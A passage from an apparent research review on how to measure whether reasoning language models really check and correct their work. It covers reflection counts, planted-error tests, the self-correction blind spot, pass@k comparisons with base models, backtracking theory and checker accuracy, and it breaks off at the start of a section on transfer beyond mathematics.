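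A model can also correct itself without announcing it, as *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (Silver, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports of several models. It can also write "wait" and carry on exactly as before. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro therefore counted a change of strategy only if the trace contained a cue phrase and GPT-4o judged that the model had really revised its plan. Under their instructions for human annotators, switching from completing the square to factoring while solving x² − 5x − 14 = 0 is a change of strategy, but fixing a sum and keeping the same method is not.

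### Following the answer through the trace

*First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) studied eight reasoning models with 7 to 685 billion parameters on five mathematics benchmarks, collecting 3,427 traces from each model. A language model identified every line in each trace that gave a possible final answer, and a program marked these answers right or wrong. The paper defines a reflection as the text between one such answer and the next.

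Suppose a model gives the answers 12, 15, 15 and 15 in one trace, and 15 is right. Of the three reflections, the first is corrective because it changes 12 to 15, and the other two only confirm the answer. Across the eight models, over 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged, and the share that corrected a wrong answer was mostly below 2%.

These shares understate how useful reflection is. In the example, only one reflection in three is corrective, but the model would have failed without it. Reflections that follow a right answer also have nothing to correct. The effect on accuracy is a better measure. The text after the first answer raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 points and took up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens, depending on the model.

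The models gave more successive answers when rechecking their work on the easier MATH problems than on AIME problems, even though their first answers were wrong more often on AIME.

Kang and colleagues' method counts only what happens after the first answer. If a model makes a mistake on line 5, fixes it on line 8 and gives its first answer on line 20, the method treats the fix as part of a successful first try. On hard problems the first answer comes late, so the method may miss more of the checking. The study therefore shows that models seldom change an answer once they have given it, but it doesn't measure how much they gain from checking their work before then.

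### What models learn from traces with many reflections

Kang and colleagues also tested what reflections contribute as training data. They took traces in which the right answer appeared more than six times and cut each one at its first answer, its second, and so on up to its sixth. The model that had written the trace then completed the response. They ended up with six training sets of 28 million tokens each. Traces with more reflections are longer, so the set cut at the first answer covered 6,754 problems and the set cut at the sixth covered 3,405.

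Kang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on each set. With traces from Qwen3-8B, training on the longest version raised average accuracy by 4.05 points compared with the shortest. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 of those points and later corrections for only 0.3, although the models wrote over 5,600 more tokens of reflection per trace. The researchers suggest that the longer traces help because they show several ways of solving the same problem.

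Most reflections in these traces probably confirmed a right answer, so the models had few corrections to learn from. Kang and colleagues addressed this in a further experiment. For each of about 6,000 problems, they collected one trace that corrected a wrong answer and one that only confirmed a right answer. They then varied how many problems contributed the corrective trace, from none to all. Llama followed a wrong answer with a right one 5.0% of the time when no problems contributed the corrective trace and 5.3% when all did. For Qwen, the rate went from 4.1% to 3.6%. Accuracy showed no clear trend for either model.

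Kang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared two models before and after reinforcement learning. In the 7-billion-parameter model, first answers became 7.7 points more accurate, while the contribution of later reflections grew by 0.1 points. In the 32-billion-parameter model, the gains were 4.6 and 0.3 points. Kang and colleagues did not test methods such as SCoRe, which reward correction directly, so those methods may still teach something that ordinary training does not.

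### Changes of strategy and the difficulty of the problem

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro looked for changes of strategy anywhere in a trace, including before the first answer. They trained three models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters by reinforcement learning and saved copies along the way. These copies wrote more than a million traces. All three models solved MATH problems, and the smallest also attempted cryptic crossword clues and Rush Hour, a sliding-block puzzle. About 6.3% of the traces contained a change of strategy. For the smallest model, traces with a change were right 2.6% of the time, compared with 16.4% for the others.

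Most of that gap comes from pooling the three tasks. The published figures imply that the smallest model made about 83% of its strategy changes in Rush Hour, which it almost never solved whether or not it changed strategy.

The same issue can arise within a single task, because a model may change strategy more often on harder problems. On MATH, the smallest model was right in 14.4% of traces where it changed strategy and 32.7% of those where it didn't. When d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro compared traces for the same problem in a regression, the gap fell from 18.4 points to 8.3, so more than half of it seems to come from differences between problems. On crosswords, the same regression gave a small advantage to traces with a change of strategy, but the estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

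The remaining 8.3-point gap could exist even if changing strategy helps, because attempts at the same problem also differ, and a model is probably more likely to change strategy when its current attempt is going badly. Suppose attempts that are going badly succeed 10% of the time if the model persists and 20% if it changes strategy, while attempts that are going well succeed 60% of the time. Changing strategy would then double the chance of success in the attempts where it happens, but traces with a change would still be right much less often than traces without one.

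To separate these effects, a researcher could restart the model many times from the point just before a change, allow the change in half the runs, and prevent it in the others. D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro did not run this experiment.

Their results may also not apply to long reasoning traces. They limited mathematics responses to 750 tokens, which leaves little room to recover after a change of plan. They found the same pattern when they gave DeepSeek-R1 the same prompt format, but R1 was right in only 54% of the MATH traces in which it didn't change its plan. Silver and colleagues measured 92% for R1 on the same 500 problems, which suggests that the format or the length limit lowered its accuracy.

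### Asking a model to reconsider

Models may reconsider only when their reasoning is already going wrong, and researchers can avoid this problem by triggering the reconsideration themselves. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro queried models again after each answer, using a sentence that began "Wait, we need to reconsider." The smallest model's accuracy on MATH rose by 8.41 points. The paper's introduction links this gain to high token entropy, but 8.41 points is the average over all traces. In a somewhat larger collection of traces, the gain was 15.4 points for the fifth with the highest entropy and 5.8 points for the rest.

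The counts of changed answers also make it possible to work out the recovery and harm rates.

| Model | First answer | After reconsidering | Recovery rate | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32.2% | 40.6% | 23% | 23% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55.1% | 61.1% | 34% | 17% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.2% | 40.0% | 22% | 37% |

The smallest model changed right answers to wrong ones at about the same rate as it corrected wrong ones. Its accuracy rose only because two thirds of its first answers were wrong. Qwen2.5-7B was more selective, though the researchers tested it on far fewer traces. Llama-3.1-8B became less accurate.

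This also helps explain the larger gain at high entropy, since the smallest model's first answers in that group were right only 19.7% of the time. Some of those attempts were probably unlucky, and a fresh attempt at the same problems would do better on average even without the reminder to reconsider. The second query also gave the model more tokens to work with. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro don't report results for a second query without the added sentence, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from reconsidering.

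### Removing and altering reflections

A simple way to remove reflections is to stop the model at its first answer. Kang and colleagues trained a small model to recognise that point while Qwen3-8B was writing. Stopping there saved 29.9% of the tokens and lowered average accuracy from 84.7% to 80.9%. Letting the model continue therefore corrected a net fifth or so of the 19.1% of answers that were wrong with early stopping. This is much more than one would expect from the small share of reflections that correct an answer.

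The loss was largest on the 2025 AIME exams, where accuracy fell from 70.8% to 65.0%. Kang and colleagues used another small model to predict which problems would benefit from reflection, and let Qwen3-8B continue to its third answer on those. This reduced the average loss to 2.9 points while still saving 24.5% of the tokens.

In *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested individual steps by slightly changing the numbers in them. They first recorded the model's answer after its full trace. They then cut the trace off after a step, made the model answer immediately, and measured the probability it gave to the recorded answer. They did this with both the original step and the altered one, and the difference between the two probabilities shows how much the step matters.

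They measured this difference twice, once with the earlier steps intact (D₁) and once with the numbers in those steps altered too (D₀). The step's score is

½(|D₁| + |D₀|)

The measurement with altered earlier steps is especially useful for self-verification. A check on correct work usually repeats a conclusion the model has already reached, so altering the check may not change the answer. But if the earlier steps contain errors, a model that uses a correct check should return to the right answer.

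Suppose that when the earlier steps are intact, the probability of the answer is 0.95 with the original check and 0.94 with the altered one. When the earlier steps are altered, the probabilities are 0.60 and 0.20. The differences are 0.01 and 0.40, and the score is their average, 0.205. Testing only with the intact steps would have made this check look useless.

Zhao and colleagues call a step "decorative" if its score is close to zero, which they counted as 0.005 or less. On MATH problems, about 35% of the steps written by Kimi-K2.6, a very large open model, were decorative, as were nearly 60% of those written by Qwen3.6-35B. Most of these steps were intermediate calculations, but some were checks.

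Deleting the lowest-scoring half of the steps and asking the model to answer from the rest largely preserved accuracy, while deleting high-scoring steps quickly reduced it. Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned a 30-billion-parameter Nemotron model on 300 traces shortened this way. Its average response to MATH problems fell from 732 tokens to 488, while accuracy stayed at 88%. The paper calls the drop in length a 66% reduction, but by these token counts it is 33%.

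In some cases, the model wrote a correct check but ignored it and kept following the altered numbers in its earlier steps. Zhao and colleagues derived a direction in activation space by contrasting high-scoring and low-scoring steps. When they added this direction to the activations for the ignored check, the model reached the right answer in up to about 51% of these cases.

The score can underestimate the importance of early steps because the model has to answer immediately after the step being scored. A step that sets up an equation may be essential to the next ten lines, but altering it will hardly change the score if the model cannot yet guess the answer. A low score is therefore better evidence that a step doesn't matter when the step is a check near the end of a trace than when it comes near the beginning.

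### Planting errors

Removing a reflection shows whether it mattered in one trace, while planting an error tests whether the model can recover when there is definitely a mistake to fix. Silver and colleagues had seven models write the first 100 tokens of a solution. Llama 3.1 405B then introduced a mistake, such as changing 1.5 to 15 or multiplication to division, and the original model continued as though it had written the mistake itself. The table shows accuracy with and without the planted error.

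| Model | School mathematics, no error | School mathematics, planted error | MATH, no error | MATH, planted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 88.0% | 10.8% | 59.0% | 18.0% |
| Nemo 12B | 87.7% | 9.3% | 45.4% | 14.4% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 90.8% | 12.1% | 57.8% | 25.4% |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 95.2% | 66.4% | 85.5% | 61.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4% | 43.1% | 75.0% | 52.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.1% | 41.8% | 85.1% | 54.0% |
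| R1 (671B) | 96.4% | 89.3% | 91.9% | 90.0% |

The self-correction that Silver and colleagues describe as "robust" was robust only in R1. The other six models lost an average of 61.6 points in school mathematics. Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, which the researchers did not class as reasoning models, still recovered from the error in over 40% of cases, so some ability to recover does not depend on reasoning training.

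QwQ's checking depended on how the solution began. When another model had written the opening, QwQ's accuracy on school mathematics with a planted error fell from 66.4% to 24.0%. Silver and colleagues noticed that QwQ often did not adopt its usual self-questioning style after these unfamiliar openings.

Tsui asked whether models that miss an error in their own text could correct it elsewhere. Each error appeared either in the model's response or in a message from the user, with the same wording. Tsui defined the blind spot as

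1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's own text) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

A value of 0 means the model does equally well in both places, and 1 means it never recovers from the error in its own text. Across 14 models without reasoning training, the blind spot averaged 64.5%. The next table shows their average accuracy, including when Tsui added "Wait" after the error.

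| Test | Error in user's message | Error in model's own text | Own text, then "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions, such as 1 + 1 | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| School mathematics | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| Harder mathematics with errors from real model solutions | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

The reasoning models had a small blind spot, or even did better with errors in their own text.

The two studies reached different conclusions but found broadly similar results. On school mathematics, Silver and colleagues' three smallest models recovered about 10% of the time, and Tsui's models averaged 18.3%. Versions of R1 did well in both studies. Silver and colleagues were responding to research suggesting that models could hardly correct themselves, so a 40% recovery rate looked impressive. Tsui compared how well each model corrected errors in its own text and in a user's message. If a model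 can correct 90% of the errors in a user's message, recovering from 40% of those in its own text looks poor.

The errors also came at different points. Silver and colleagues planted them early, so the models still had most of the solution to write and could detect a conflict with the question. In one example, the altered solution uses an overtime rate of 1.5 times normal pay, and Llama 3.3 then writes that the rate in the problem is 1.2. In Tsui's trivial questions, the error is the finished answer, such as "The answer is 3", after which the model can end its response. An error in a user's message always requires a new reply, which gives the model a chance to solve the problem again.

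This may explain part of the effect of "Wait", which reduced the blind spot by 89.3% without training. The word makes the model continue when it might otherwise have stopped. But every problem in Tsui's tests contains an error, so the results do not measure how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a right answer, as injected doubt sometimes did in Theron's experiments.

Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data. In several popular collections of instruction examples, the typical response contains no correction words. In two collections written by reasoning models, the typical trace contains 30 in one and 170 in the other. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 such traces reduced its blind spot by 76%. On school mathematics, its accuracy rose from 1.9% to 36.3% when the error was in its own text, but fell from 65.2% to 55.6% when the error was in the user's message. The fall also makes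 the blind spot smaller, so evaluators should report both accuracies as well as the ratio.

A model that recovers well from planted errors may do much worse with its own. Tsui collected mistakes that models with 7 to 8 billion parameters had made and left uncorrected, then presented them to the same models in a user's message. The models reached the right answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases. In those cases, they had the knowledge to catch the mistake but had missed it in their own work. In the rest, they may have lacked the knowledge or failed to use it.

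### A short protocol for judging a trained model

An evaluator can combine these tests as follows.

1. Compare the trained model with the original and with a version that had the same amount of training but earned rewards only for right answers. Run all three several times on the same new problems and count every token.
2. Record each answer in every trace and use a program to mark it. Report the accuracy of first and final answers, the recovery and harm rates, and the number of tokens after the first answer.
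3. Stop the traces at the first answer and see how much accuracy falls. Spend the saved tokens on extra attempts and a majority vote to see whether that works better. To test a check that comes before the first answer, restart the model many times from just before it, and block the check in half of the runs.
4. Plant errors, preferably ones that the model made in other attempts, and mix in unaltered solutions to measure false alarms. Present the same errors in a user's message to find out whether the model can correct them there. For tasks with exact rules, also grade where the model backtracks to, as Beresnev and colleagues did.

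The training has improved self-verification if the model corrects more of its wrong first answers without changing many more right ones to wrong, and if the gain disappears when the model is prevented from checking its answers. If first answers become more accurate but the model doesn't correct a larger share of the wrong ones, it has probably become better at solving problems in general.

Some of these measurements need an AI judge, for example to find the answers in a trace or decide whether a strategy has changed. The evaluator should first compare the judge with people who label the same traces without seeing its verdicts or knowing whether the final answer was right.

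Simple agreement can be misleading when the judge is looking for something rare, because a judge that always says "no" will usually be right. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement, p, with the agreement expected by chance, e:

κ = (p − e)/(1 − e)

When d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro reworded the instructions to their judge, its verdicts agreed more than 98% of the time, but kappa was only 0.66 to 0.77, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance.

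The sample also has to be large enough. Their judge matched the majority of human annotators on 18 of 20 traces, which is consistent with a true agreement rate anywhere from about 70% to 97%. Kang and colleagues ran a much larger check, in which people reviewed 426 answers that their software had extracted from 100 traces and accepted 94% of them. But this check does not measure how many answers the software missed. If the software missed a wrong first answer that the model later corrected, the model would appear to have been right the first time. Reviewers should therefore also search some complete traces for missed answers.

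Tsui compared the main judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, with two other AI models on 238 responses, and all three agreed on 95% of them. Tsui also reviewed 100 samples from each test by hand, which could catch mistakes the AI judges share. In d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro's study, though, pairs of human annotators agreed on only 70% of traces on average, with a kappa of 0.42. When people disagree this often, the evaluator should tighten the definition and have them relabel the traces before relying on a judge.

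## Measuring whether the training adds ability or uses what was there

A trained model can score higher than its base model for three reasons. It may solve problems the base model could not, it may more reliably solve problems the base model solved only occasionally, or it may write more tokens per problem. If training mainly improves reliability, sampling the base model many times and checking the answers would find most of the same solutions. Gains would also stop once the model regularly solved the problems it used to solve occasionally. In early 2025, *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* similarly distinguished more efficient search from new ways of reasoning, and called the public evidence for new ways of reasoning weak.

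### Counting successes over many attempts

The usual test of reach is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. Researchers generate n attempts, where n is at least k, count the c correct ones, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, so the fraction is the chance that k attempts drawn from the n are all wrong. If 2 of 16 attempts are correct, pass@1 is 1 − 14/16, or 12.5%, and pass@8 is 1 − 3,003/12,870, or 76.7%.

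Training can raise pass@k at small k while lowering it at large k. Suppose a base model solves problem A in 10% of attempts and problem B in 1%, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0%. Average pass@1 rises from 5.5% to 45%, but average pass@256 falls from about 96% to 50%.

Pass@k has several weaknesses as a measure of ability. A model that fails a problem 256 times in a row may still have a success rate of up to about 1.2% on it (the 95% confidence limit). Lucky guesses also inflate the score when k is large. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would be right at least once in 1,024 attempts 64% of the time. And because k counts attempts, not tokens, a model with longer traces uses more compute at the same k. Only a comparison at equal compute removes that advantage.

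### Base models catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, applied this test to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. For mathematics, they used Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B. The trained versions did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of university-level quantitative problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead with 128 attempts. The results followed the same pattern for code and for problems with images.

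In a separate training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell. Six reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar results. With each, the trained model's pass@1 stayed more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256, so training had only partly enabled the model to solve reliably in one attempt what the base model could solve in 256.

Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the result. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to problems that the models got right less than 5% of the time. On school mathematics, the base model produced at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME problems, the counts were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. A programming solution must pass a set of tests, so guessing one is hardly possible.

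Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model sets the limit for this kind of training. Part of their evidence is that the base model assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, but they checked this on only two problems, and the pass@k results are much stronger evidence. Pass@k can also detect when training expands the range of problems a model can solve, since a 7-billion-parameter model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's traces scored well above its base model at every k. However, the mathematics runs rewarded correct answers rather than corrections, so they do not test methods such as SCoRe.

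### Reflection before reinforcement learning

If reinforcement learning mostly draws out existing abilities, signs of self-correction should appear in base models. Essential AI's *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) reports tests for these signs in 40 copies of OLMo-2 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The copies were saved at different points in pre-training, the initial training on a large body of text. The researchers gave each copy a flawed solution, added "Wait," and let it continue. Some flawed solutions came from other models, and the rest were the model's own failed attempts.

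The researchers tested 40 copies on six sets of tasks, for 240 combinations. They found at least one case of reflection on another model's errors in 231 of them, and on the model's own errors in 154. Accuracy on the flawed solutions also rose with the amount of pre-training.

Requiring only one case in a whole set of tasks sets a low standard. The researchers also counted every right answer as reflection, even if the model never mentioned an error, so some of these answers may have been lucky second attempts. But the tests of the model's own errors were hard, because they included only questions that every copy of the same size had got wrong. The results show that base models can sometimes make use of a prompt to reconsider, but because the researchers supplied the "Wait", they don't show whether the models would reconsider unprompted.

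Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, studied where unprompted backtracking comes from. They ran the same reasoning traces through the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and a reasoning model DeepSeek had built from it, then compared the two. For each model, they averaged the activations from 8 to 13 tokens before a backtrack and subtracted the overall average. This gave a direction they could add to a model's activations, much as Cheng and colleagues did with confidence.

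Adding the base model's direction to the reasoning model made it write "wait" and "hmm" far more often. The reasoning model's own direction worked about equally well, and the two were similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.74 (identical directions would score 1). Neither direction made the base model backtrack. The base model therefore already had an internal signal that could trigger backtracking, and fine-tuning added the connection between that signal and the behaviour.

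This evidence comes from one pair of models, and the reasoning model learned by imitating traces, so it is weak evidence about reinforcement learning. The direction was also active in much of the text where no backtracking followed. Ward and colleagues think the direction is one of several signals that work together.

### Why one model improved and another stalled

The habits a model starts with can determine how much it gains from reinforcement learning. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) gave two base models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, identical training on Countdown. Both started with low scores, but after 250 steps Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%.

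The researchers used GPT-4o-mini to count four habits in the models' solutions: checking results, backtracking, setting subgoals, and working backwards from the target. Before training, Qwen showed all four much more often than Llama. Reinforcement learning can strengthen a habit only if that habit appears in successful attempts, so it had little to strengthen in Llama.

To test this explanation, Gandhi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on Countdown solutions that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written to show chosen habits. After the same reinforcement learning, Llama matched or exceeded Qwen. It did equally well when every example solution ended in a wrong answer. An example can therefore teach a model to test a combination, reject it and try another, even if the search in the example never succeeds. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model's successful searches.

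When the examples contained placeholder text as long as the real solutions, Llama stayed at about 30% to 35%, which is good evidence that longer responses alone don't explain the gain. After Llama had learned all four habits, reinforcement learning strengthened checking and backtracking and weakened the other two.

In a further experiment, the researchers intervened during pre-training. They selected mathematical web pages that contained the habits, had a larger model rewrite them as questions with worked reasoning, and trained Llama on 8.3 million tokens of the rewritten text. With reinforcement learning, Llama then improved about as much as Qwen did. A version trained on similar pages without the habits improved much less. All of these tests used Countdown, which rewards trial and error, and other tasks may depend on different habits.

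Comparisons with a base model may therefore depend on what that model saw in pre-training. If Qwen's pre-training happened to include more checking and backtracking, reinforcement learning on Qwen will seem to draw out an existing ability. Llama has to be taught these behaviors before the same training, so the ability will seem new.

### Longer training and help from a teacher

One reply to Yue and colleagues is that most reinforcement learning runs are too short. NVIDIA researchers developed ProRL for much longer runs. It periodically resets the reference model, which limits how far the trained model can drift. NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* reports that ProRL extended what models could solve, but that progress stalled after thousands of steps and sometimes reversed.

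In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), four of whom had also worked on ProRL, tested the released ProRL models and several others. The models attempted each question between 1,024 and 16,384 times, and the researchers recorded which questions each model solved at least once. The questions covered mathematics, code, logic, science and factual recall.

| Trained model | Solved before and after | Gained | Lost | Never solved |
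|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL 1.5B, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1 7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |

Every model lost more questions than it gained. Some of the changes must be noise, because a model that solves a question once in n attempts on average has a 37% chance of failing in all n. But noise alone would produce about as many gains as losses, so it cannot explain 48 gains against 175 losses. It could easily explain the 16 gains and 23 losses of the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 model. The comparison may also favour the starting models in mathematics, since their answers were more varied and so more likely to include a lucky guess.

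Results on individual tasks support both sides of the argument. On a hard graph-colouring task, the starting model solved 12% of problems in one attempt and ProRL solved 96%, but both solved all of them within 2,048 attempts. On a task about counting animals' legs, ProRL solved 28% in one attempt and the starting model 4%, but with 1,024 attempts ProRL solved 30% and the starting model 40%. On three other puzzle tasks, ProRL stayed ahead up to the largest number of attempts. Long training can therefore extend the range of problems a model can solve on some tasks, even if that range shrinks more on others.

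Wu and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the same mathematics problems in two separate ways, by reinforcement learning and by supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions. On the Minerva benchmark, the model trained by reinforcement learning solved 40.8% of problems in a single attempt (pass@1), compared with 36.0% for the fine-tuned model. With 256 attempts per problem, the fine-tuned model solved 66.9%, the base model 63.2% and the model trained by reinforcement learning 55.2%. Worked solutions can introduce methods from outside the model, whereas reinforcement learning uses only the model's own attempts.

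This limit is most severe on the hardest problems, because a group of attempts that all fail provides no training signal. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) used a small amount of teaching to get past this limit. They had the model attempt each training problem 256 times to find those it could barely solve or not solve at all. They then chose 10 problems that the model first solved after just over 32 attempts and 10 that lay just beyond its reach, and fine-tuned it on a teacher's solutions to them. They had prompted the teacher for explicit self-reflection and several approaches. After fine-tuning, they trained the model with ordinary reinforcement learning, and they ran the whole cycle three times.

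Across five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, average pass@256 on three mathematics tests rose by 9.8 points over the starting models, and pass@1 rose in every model. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered average pass@256 by 0.5 points. Critiques may help for a similar reason, since Wu and Raghunathan's verifier feedback raised first-attempt accuracy after ordinary reinforcement learning had stopped improving it.

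The result reopens the question of whether training adds ability, but it doesn't contradict Yue and colleagues, who had already found that imitating a stronger model can expand the range of problems a model can solve. It suggests that a few dozen well-chosen examples may be enough if reinforcement learning follows. However, the gain came from the examples and reinforcement learning together, and the teacher's solutions contained new mathematical ideas as well as reflection.

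### When one long search loses to many short attempts

Training a model to backtrack makes its solutions longer, and the same compute could produce several direct attempts instead. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* compares these two uses of compute in small models trained from scratch, with 17 million parameters for Countdown and 38 million for Sudoku. For each game, one model learned from written-out searches, including the dead ends, and made one long search per problem. Another learned only from correct solutions and made many separate attempts, which a program checked to pick out a correct one.

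At equal compute, the separate attempts did better on Countdown and the long search did better on Sudoku. Part of the reason is that a model compares each new token with all the earlier ones, so the compute for these comparisons grows with the square of the text's length. One search of 4,096 tokens takes as much of this compute as 16 attempts of 1,024 tokens each.

The search model also copied the weaknesses of its examples. The program that produced them solved only 57% of the Countdown problems, and the model tended to make many mistakes on the same problems where the program did. The direct model usually found an answer in fewer than ten attempts. Increasing model size improved the direct model but not the search model, which was already close to the limit of its training data. Leaving out one step of each written search, so that the model had to work it out without writing it down, made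 the search model about as good as the direct one.

Sudoku puzzles have much deeper search trees, with about 60 empty cells in the hard puzzles used here. The researchers give this depth as a main reason for the different result. A direct attempt must get a long series of choices right, while a search can keep the good ones and revise the rest. The program also solved nearly all the Sudoku puzzles, so its searches were better examples.

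Reinforcement learning then affected the two Countdown models differently. The direct model solved over 40% of test problems in one attempt, but it had already solved these problems within 64 attempts before this training, and extra attempts now helped much less. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern. The search model improved at every level of compute and solved nearly 70% of problems, compared with 57% for the program it had imitated. It also moved away from that program's search order. At least in this small case, reinforcement learning helped a model that had learned to backtrack find better ways of searching.

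### Why backtracking can make hard problems affordable

Beresnev and colleagues summarise a theory by Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua that gives conditions under which a model can avoid an exponentially long search. The model must have at least some fixed chance of writing a correct next step. When a branch is wrong, it must also return to the latest point from which it can still complete the solution. A validator must detect that the branch is wrong, which is often much easier than finding the solution.

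As a simplified example of what backtracking can save, suppose a solution has 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time. If it starts again after every failure, it needs 2²⁰, or about a million, attempts at the solution on average. If it learns of each mistake at once and retries only that step, it needs about 40 tries at individual steps. The saving is smaller when the model learns of mistakes late, and it depends on returning to the right point.

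*Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models* examines which training methods produce this behaviour. It uses a graph in which W branches leave a fork and only one leads to the target. Each branch has K pairs of points, with L parallel edges joining the points in each pair. A model that has gone down the wrong branch must return through all K pairs. At the point nearer the fork in each pair, only one edge continues towards the fork, while L edges lead back to the other point.

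Supervised fine-tuning on perfect routes strengthens only the forward moves, because the examples contain no return moves. The time to reach a target then grows in proportion to W × L^K. Reinforcement learning rewards reaching the target and penalises long routes, so it also strengthens the return moves, and the time grows in proportion to W × K. With 3 branches (W), 5 edges (L) and 10 pairs (K), W × L^K is about 29 million and W × K is 30. A model that imitates the traces of the reinforcement-trained model achieves the same reduction in time.

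The proof covers a very simple model whose next move depends only on its current one, not on the target it has to reach, but it still shows a problem with asking whether an ability is new. Both trained models can eventually reach every target, so they would look equal with unlimited attempts. In practice, a model can complete a solution that takes 30 steps but not one that takes 29 million.

### How accurate checking must be

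These arguments assume that the model reliably finds out when it has made a mistake. In *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning*, Yu, Xia and colleagues (2025) worked out what happens when the model has to rely on its own imperfect checks. In their simplified problem, a solution has n steps, and the model proposes a correct step with probability μ. Its check accepts a wrong step with probability e₊ and rejects a correct one with probability e₋. After a rejection, the model tries the same step again.

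Without checks, the chance of a fully correct solution is μⁿ. With checks and unlimited retries, the chance that an accepted step is right is

μ(1 − e₋) / [μ(1 − e₋) + (1 − μ)e₊]

This is larger than μ exactly when e₊ + e₋ is less than 1, so a check only has to be better than a coin toss. The next table shows a 10-step problem in which 90% of proposed steps are right.

| Wrong steps accepted | Right steps rejected | Correct solutions | Average steps tried per correct solution |
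|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | No checks | 34.9% | 10 |
| 60% | 20% | 44.9% | 12.8 |
| 20% | 20% | 76.0% | 13.5 |
| 5% | 90% | 58.2% | 105 |
| 60% | 60% | 21.4% | 23.8 |

The condition is much easier to meet than the break-even precision calculated from Theron's experiments, because it assumes that a false alarm only leads to another try with the same chance of success. In Theron's experiments, a false alarm often led a model to abandon correct work and end with a wrong answer. Real models often fail repeatedly at the same step, and Yu and colleagues show that checking then helps only if false rejections are rarer.

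They also analysed a version that returns to an earlier step after m rejections in a row. When the problem is long enough and m is large enough, this does better than retrying the current step if the model rejects steps more often after a mistake than on a correct path. With the figures in the table's second row, the model rejects 22% of steps on a correct path, so it would have to reject more than 22% after a mistake for backtracking to do better.

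Tests with models of 1 to 16 million parameters were consistent with this. Backtracking helped in Sudoku, where a bad grid often visibly breaks a rule, but not in long multiplication, where finding an error means redoing the earlier work. Learning to check also made the smaller models better at multiplication even with checking turned off, much as training models to judge solutions made them better at solving problems in Chen and colleagues' experiments.

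Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on multiplication problems like those in training, but hardly changed it on longer ones. The models rejected fewer right steps and accepted more wrong ones, so their checks became more lenient without becoming more accurate overall. Yu and colleagues explain that each false rejection uses up some of a limited number of steps, so reducing these errors quickly increases reward. Higher accuracy and more frequent checking are therefore weak evidence that a model has become better at telling right steps from wrong ones.

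### What solved open problems can tell us

AI systems solved several long-standing open problems in mathematics in 2026. A model cannot copy the solution to an open problem from its training text, so these results are strong evidence that the complete systems can produce new mathematics. They also make it hard to argue that language models can only repeat solutions they have seen.

Results from systems that can combine a stronger base model, further training, many attempts and outside proof checkers provide much less evidence about self-verification training. A proof checker, in particular, finds errors that the model would otherwise have to find itself. DeepSeek's proof-writing model presents the same difficulty on a smaller scale, since it combined checks of its own proofs with a large search.

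Pass@k is little help with open problems, because if a base model's chance of success is one in a billion, no practical number of attempts will distinguish that chance from zero. A more useful experiment would compare two runs of the same system, with the same tools and compute, that differ only in whether the model was trained to check its work.

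## Testing whether the gains carry over beyond mathematics

Most of the training described so far used mathematics, code or puzzles, but developers want the benefits to extend to fields such as medicine and law. Transfer means improvement in a domain that was not in the training data. Higher scores in a new domain could have several causes, so they do not show that self-verification has transferred.

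### Four claims about transfer

| Claim | What would establish it |
|---|---|
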